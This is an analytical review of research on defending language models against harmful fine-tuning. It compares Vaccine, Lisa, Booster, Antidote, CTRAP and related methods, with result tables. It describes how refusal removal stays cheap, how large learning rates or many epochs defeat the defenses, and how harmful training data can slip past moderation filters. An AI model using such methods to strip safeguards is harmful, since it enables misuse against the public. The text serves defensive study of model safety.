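Zloczower and colleagues included an undefended model in their attacks on open weights, which the BECON team did not. In most of their runs, the timing was similar with and without a defense, which suggests that the defenses usually added little work for an attacker. They did not measure the smallest training budget that would break each defense. They took their early measurements while the learning rate was still warming up for a three-epoch run, and an attacker planning a shorter run could raise the rate sooner.

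Removing refusals from an undefended model is also cheap. Rosati and colleagues cite 2023 experiments in which doing so for several Llama 2 models cost less than $200. If a defense made this ten times as expensive, the cost would still be under $2,000, which might deter a casual user but not a determined group.

Making attacks harder on average can be useful, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge, but it does not provide security in the worst case. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and SEAM and found that safeguards of this kind can also fail without any fine-tuning.

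### Are these tests fair to defenses built for a service?

In a fine-tuning service, a defense only has to last until the provider stops training. Resistance too weak to be of much use on published weights could therefore be enough. For this reason, Rosati and colleagues list Vaccine among the defenses for services.

Qi and colleagues recommend judging a defense against the attacker its designers described. By that standard, the failures on published weights count only against using Vaccine or Booster to protect such weights, which Huang did not claim they could do.

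These defenses are still worth testing for that purpose. Hossain and colleagues point out that a developer who wants a safeguard inside an open-weight model has to look for one among alignment-stage methods like these. Qi and colleagues add that a closed model's weights could be stolen or leaked. A provider who relied on Booster would then face the same attacks as an open-weight developer.

Hossain and colleagues also ran a test closer to what Booster was designed for. They limited the LoRA attack to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, then searched for the Booster settings that best resisted it. The tuned Booster reduced the StrongREJECT score under this weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, the score was at least 0.82 on every model, with or without tuning.

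Hossain and colleagues' results help test the suspicion that Booster does badly in other people's tests because they configure it badly. Better settings made a large difference on one model when the attack was small, so poor tuning probably explains some of the poor results. Booster still failed against the large attack with better settings, but Hossain and colleagues had tuned it only against the small one. Settings chosen for a stronger attack might do somewhat better.

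The weakened attack only approximates a fine-tuning service. It is easier to withstand because it ran for far fewer steps than Huang's own tests, but harder because the attacker could still search for the most damaging learning rate. Tuning a defense against a known attack is partly realistic, because a provider knows its training settings in advance, though not its customers' data.

Booster also lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, even after tuning. Accuracy was about 0.45 without the defense, and it fell by 0.14 with Booster's default settings and by 0.08 with the tuned ones. If a fine-tuning service used Booster, every customer would start from the weakened model, including those who upload only harmless data.

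## Huang's own tests of his defenses, and what he built next

Huang spent the summer of 2024 as an intern at Dolby Laboratories, working on defenses that a provider applies after fine-tuning. The resulting paper, *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024), begins by reporting that his earlier defenses Vaccine and Lisa, along with two methods by other teams, fail when fine-tuning uses a large learning rate or many epochs.

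The preprint appeared in August 2024, about two weeks before Booster, so it could not include tests of it. Qi and colleagues published their study of RepNoise and TAR months later. Huang and colleagues credit Rosati's team with noticing the effect of the learning rate even before the preprint.

### What happened to Vaccine and Lisa

The tests used Llama2-7B and 5,000 user examples, 20% of them harmful. The tables give harmful scores, followed in brackets by accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics task. The last column covers Antidote, the new method.

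With 20 epochs and different learning rates:

| Learning rate | Undefended | Vaccine | Lisa | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 52.8 (4.3) | 46.5 (1.8) | 52.3 (4.0) | 53.5 (4.1) |
| 0.000001 | 70.3 (14.0) | 66.0 (10.9) | 55.0 (5.7) | 61.8 (11.2) |
| 0.00001 | 80.1 (23.1) | 79.4 (25.5) | 64.4 (13.6) | 65.6 (17.5) |
| 0.0001 | 77.8 (21.9) | 80.6 (24.2) | 73.2 (21.9) | 65.3 (16.1) |
| 0.001 | 79.8 (23.3) | 77.5 (25.8) | 77.3 (24.7) | 68.8 (20.4) |

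With a learning rate of 0.0001 and different numbers of epochs:

| Epochs | Undefended | Vaccine | Lisa | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5 (21.0) | 75.8 (20.4) | 55.4 (4.5) | 61.5 (13.6) |
| 5 | 78.9 (25.8) | 82.1 (26.0) | 54.8 (4.5) | 66.8 (17.8) |
| 10 | 79.9 (26.5) | 79.6 (25.1) | 71.5 (21.7) | 66.6 (19.8) |
| 20 | 77.8 (21.9) | 80.6 (24.2) | 73.2 (21.9) | 65.3 (16.1) |
| 40 | 78.7 (24.6) | 80.4 (22.6) | 75.0 (24.4) | 63.6 (13.9) |

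Vaccine gave no clear protection at learning rates of 0.00001 or above. Huang's original tests used a rate in that range, so a high learning rate can't fully explain the result. The attack also used five times as many examples as the main Vaccine test, and in the Lisa paper, Vaccine had already lost most of its advantage with that many examples.

Lisa's low harmful scores mostly came from runs in which the model learned little. After 5 epochs, the model's harmful score was 54.8, but it solved only 4.5% of the mathematics problems. After 10 epochs, it solved 21.7% and its harmful score was 71.5. Lisa did better on SST2, the sentiment task, where it lowered the harmful score from 79.4 to 68.2 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and lost only two points of accuracy.

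Huang and colleagues explain that large or numerous updates undo Vaccine's robustness and move the weights too far for Lisa's penalty to restrain them.

All these scores are high because the models were not very safe to begin with. At the lowest learning rate, fine-tuning can hardly have changed the undefended model, yet moderation still flagged over half of its answers. The experiment therefore shows how little Vaccine and Lisa added to weak safety training, but is less informative about models that start with a harmful score near zero, as in the Booster experiments.

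The preprint also argues that providers need large learning rates to get good accuracy on users' tasks. The GSM8K results don't support this for ordinary fine-tuning, because the undefended model was about as accurate at 0.00001 as at 0.001, but they do for Lisa, where accuracy rose from 13.6 to 24.7. When Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) published *Antidote* at ICML, a machine learning conference, they kept the finding about failures in the abstract but dropped the statement that such settings are necessary.

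### Antidote: removing weights after fine-tuning

Antidote leaves both the safety training and the user's fine-tuning unchanged. Once fine-tuning has finished, the provider looks for the weights that matter most for harmful output and sets them to zero. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a set of harmful prompts with harmful answers. The provider holds this set, which is separate from the user's data.
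2. Give every weight an importance score, h_j = average of |w_j| · ‖X_j‖, where w_j is the weight and X_j is the input that the weight multiplies.
3. Set the highest-scoring weights to zero, up to a chosen share α of the total.

Antidote would remove a weight of 0.5 with an input of size 4 before a weight of 1.0 with an input of size 1, because the first scores 2.0 and the second scores 1.0. The score comes from research on model compression, where engineers delete the lowest-scoring weights because the model can do without them, whereas Antidote deletes the weights that score highest on harmful data.

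No step in Antidote depends on the learning rate or the number of epochs, and its results are fairly steady across both. Its harmful score was 11 to 15 points below the undefended model's at learning rates of 0.00001 and above, and 12 to 15 points below at every number of epochs tested. Antidote also lowered the score from 80.3 to 64.8 on Mistral-7B and from 80.9 to 59.4 on Gemma-7B.

Antidote's protection was steady but not strong. In most of these runs, moderation still flagged about two thirds of the answers from models treated with it, so a provider could hardly offer such a model to the public.

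Antidote also made the models worse at mathematics. After 40 epochs, accuracy was 13.9% with Antidote and 24.6% without it. Huang and colleagues describe the average loss across learning rates as a "marginal" 0.38 points, but their table shows a drop from 17.32 to 13.86, or 3.46 points. They also understate the benefit in their text, reporting a 6.56-point reduction in the harmful score where the table shows 9.16. Accuracy fell less on SST2, by about two points.

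Removing more weights makes the model safer but less useful. On SST2, removing 15% of the weights gave a harmful score of 58.9 and an accuracy of 91.06. Removing 25% lowered the harmful score only slightly, to 57.0, while accuracy fell to 80.05.

It is doubtful whether Antidote finds what Huang and colleagues call "harmful parameters". When they used harmless data in the first step instead, the average harmful score rose only from 67.35 to 68.48. In another test, they removed the largest weights without using any data, and the score was 72.1, compared with 69.3 when they used 1,000 harmful examples. The harmful data helps a little, but most of the effect seems to come from removing large or generally important weights.

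To support their explanation, Huang and colleagues report that removing the weights brought the model's internal activations on safety examples closer to those of the aligned model. This suggests that some of the original safety training had survived fine-tuning. The result is consistent with Antidote restoring refusals, but it doesn't show that the deleted weights were specifically responsible for harm.

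Antidote added 0.04 hours to a process that took 1.70 hours on one H100 processor, and it did not increase peak memory. Lisa, by comparison, raised the memory needed for fine-tuning from 33 to 53 gigabytes. However, a provider must repeat Antidote for every customer's model.

Combining Antidote with the earlier defenses gives small gains. Averaged over three proportions of harmful data, Antidote alone scored 63.43 (lower is better), Antidote with Vaccine 60.97, and Antidote with Lisa 61.20. Using all three gave 62.67, which is worse than either pair.

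This design suits a fine-tuning service because the provider can treat the model after the user's training and before anyone can query it, without predicting what the user will upload. Someone who holds the weights can skip the treatment. If a developer applied Antidote before publishing a model, anyone who downloaded it could still fine-tune it afterward, and the method would not make that harder.

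### T-Vaccine, CTRAP and Pharmacist

Huang's later work with other teams returns to the alignment stage. Each of these methods deals with a different weakness.

T-Vaccine, which Guozhi Liu, Huang and colleagues introduced in October 2024, mainly reduces the memory Vaccine needs. In the Antidote experiments, alignment took 56 gigabytes of memory with Vaccine and 35 without it. T-Vaccine saves memory by perturbing only the layers with the largest gradients on harmful data, on the theory that the others matter less for safety. Using less memory does not in itself make Vaccine's protection last longer, and T-Vaccine did poorly when Hossain and colleagues tested it against a range of attacks.

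*CTRAP* (2025), by Biao Yi, Huang and colleagues, takes a different approach to the attacker. Vaccine and Booster try to keep the model safe during harmful fine-tuning. CTRAP tries to make the model useless if someone trains it toward harm. In simplified form, its objective uses a simulated harmful step, as Booster's does:

minimize A(w) + λ · C(w′), where w′ is the model after one simulated harmful step

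A is the ordinary alignment loss, which keeps the released model safe and capable. C measures how far the shifted model is from answering ordinary conversation with a fixed error token, so minimizing C trains that model to output the token instead of a useful reply. λ sets the weight of C.

CTRAP's trap did not work well in an outside test by Zloczower and colleagues, who ran long attacks on open-weight models. On Zephyr at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while general ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. Random guessing would score roughly 0.25 on their multiple-choice tests, so the model was far from collapse. CTRAP had also lowered general ability before the attack, from 0.664 in the undefended Zephyr to 0.574.

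This was a single run, and Zloczower and colleagues tuned the settings for Vaccine but not for CTRAP. Better settings might have produced a stronger trap.

Even a trap that worked would cause problems for a fine-tuning service. Huang and colleagues write in their survey of the field that customers upload harmful data by accident more often than on purpose. If a few bad examples triggered the collapse, an innocent customer would get back a broken model, but if it took a large amount of harmful training, smaller attacks would get through.

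In *Pharmacist* (2025), Guozhi Liu, Qi Mu, Huang and colleagues argue that limitations in safety-training data often keep Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster from being both efficient and protective. They treat the choice of examples as an optimization problem and train on the selected subset. With ordinary safety training, using the subset was 2.46 times as fast as using the full set.

The choice of data matters for Booster, which lost most of its protection when Nguyen and colleagues cut its safety and harmful data to 1,000 examples each. A well-chosen subset might prevent some of that loss. But Pharmacist changes only what the model learns before release, so an attacker with the weights can keep training it just as before.

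In *Virus* (January 2025), Huang and colleagues showed that harmful training data can get past a moderation filter, and concluded that screening customers' uploads is not enough either.

### Huang's answers to critics

Huang's most direct answers are in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey that he and his coauthors have kept updating. An early version has an appendix of advice that they say comes from their "bitter submission experience" with peer reviewers. The appendix gives the reviewers' objections only as Huang and colleagues remember them.

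Some reviewers wanted GPT-4 to judge the answers instead of the free moderation model. Huang and colleagues concede that GPT-4 matches human judgment well and recommend it to anyone who can afford it. They justify using the free model mainly by its lower cost, which is understandable for a university group but doesn't make the harmful scores more accurate.

They also concede that LoRA tests are weaker evidence than tests that update all the weights or use reinforcement learning, both of which they expect reviewers to request. They used LoRA because it needs far less computing power.

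Another likely request is to test a model that its developer has already aligned, such as Llama2-7B-chat. Huang and colleagues have a better argument against this request. Vaccine and Booster are safety training methods, so it makes sense to start with a model that has had no safety training. With a chat model, some unknown part of the developer's training could be the reason a defense seems to work. But the resulting models may be much less safe than commercial ones, as the Antidote scores suggest.

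Some reviewers also thought it unrealistic to assume that the defender has a dataset of harmful questions with safe answers. Huang and colleagues reply that safety training is almost impossible without one. Their reply seems right for a provider, which already needs such data for ordinary alignment.

Like their critics, they write that the harmful examples used for defense, attack and testing should all be different. Given the overlaps that Nguyen and colleagues found, Huang's own experiments apparently fell short of this rule.

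The survey defends the low learning rate of 0.00001 for much the same reasons as the Vaccine paper. This is hard to reconcile with the Antidote preprint's argument that good accuracy requires larger rates. If the low rate itself limits the harm, some of the safety in Huang's tests comes from the provider's cautious choice of rate and would exist without any special defense.

Their answer about published weights has two parts. They first question why anyone would attack their own copy of a model, and why the original developer should be responsible for its output. Here they treat harmful fine-tuning mainly as a problem of legal liability and overlook people who want a model to help them do harm.

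The second part is more persuasive. Huang and colleagues say that defense is very hard in this setting because owners control the training and "might adopt larger optimization steps to subvert the aligned model", and they call themselves "pessimistic" about it. They therefore accepted the main point of the attacks on open weights before Zloczower and colleagues ran them.

They are less clear about the study by Qi and colleagues. In the survey, they credit it, along with Antidote, with showing that early defenses are sensitive to training settings. But they also write that its claims have become "very controversial among the community", without saying who disputes them or why. Qi and colleagues did not test Huang's methods, so this comment does not defend his own work.

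Huang does not appear to have published a reply to Zloczower and colleagues. T-Vaccine, CTRAP and Pharmacist all came out before their study, so none of them can be a reply to it.
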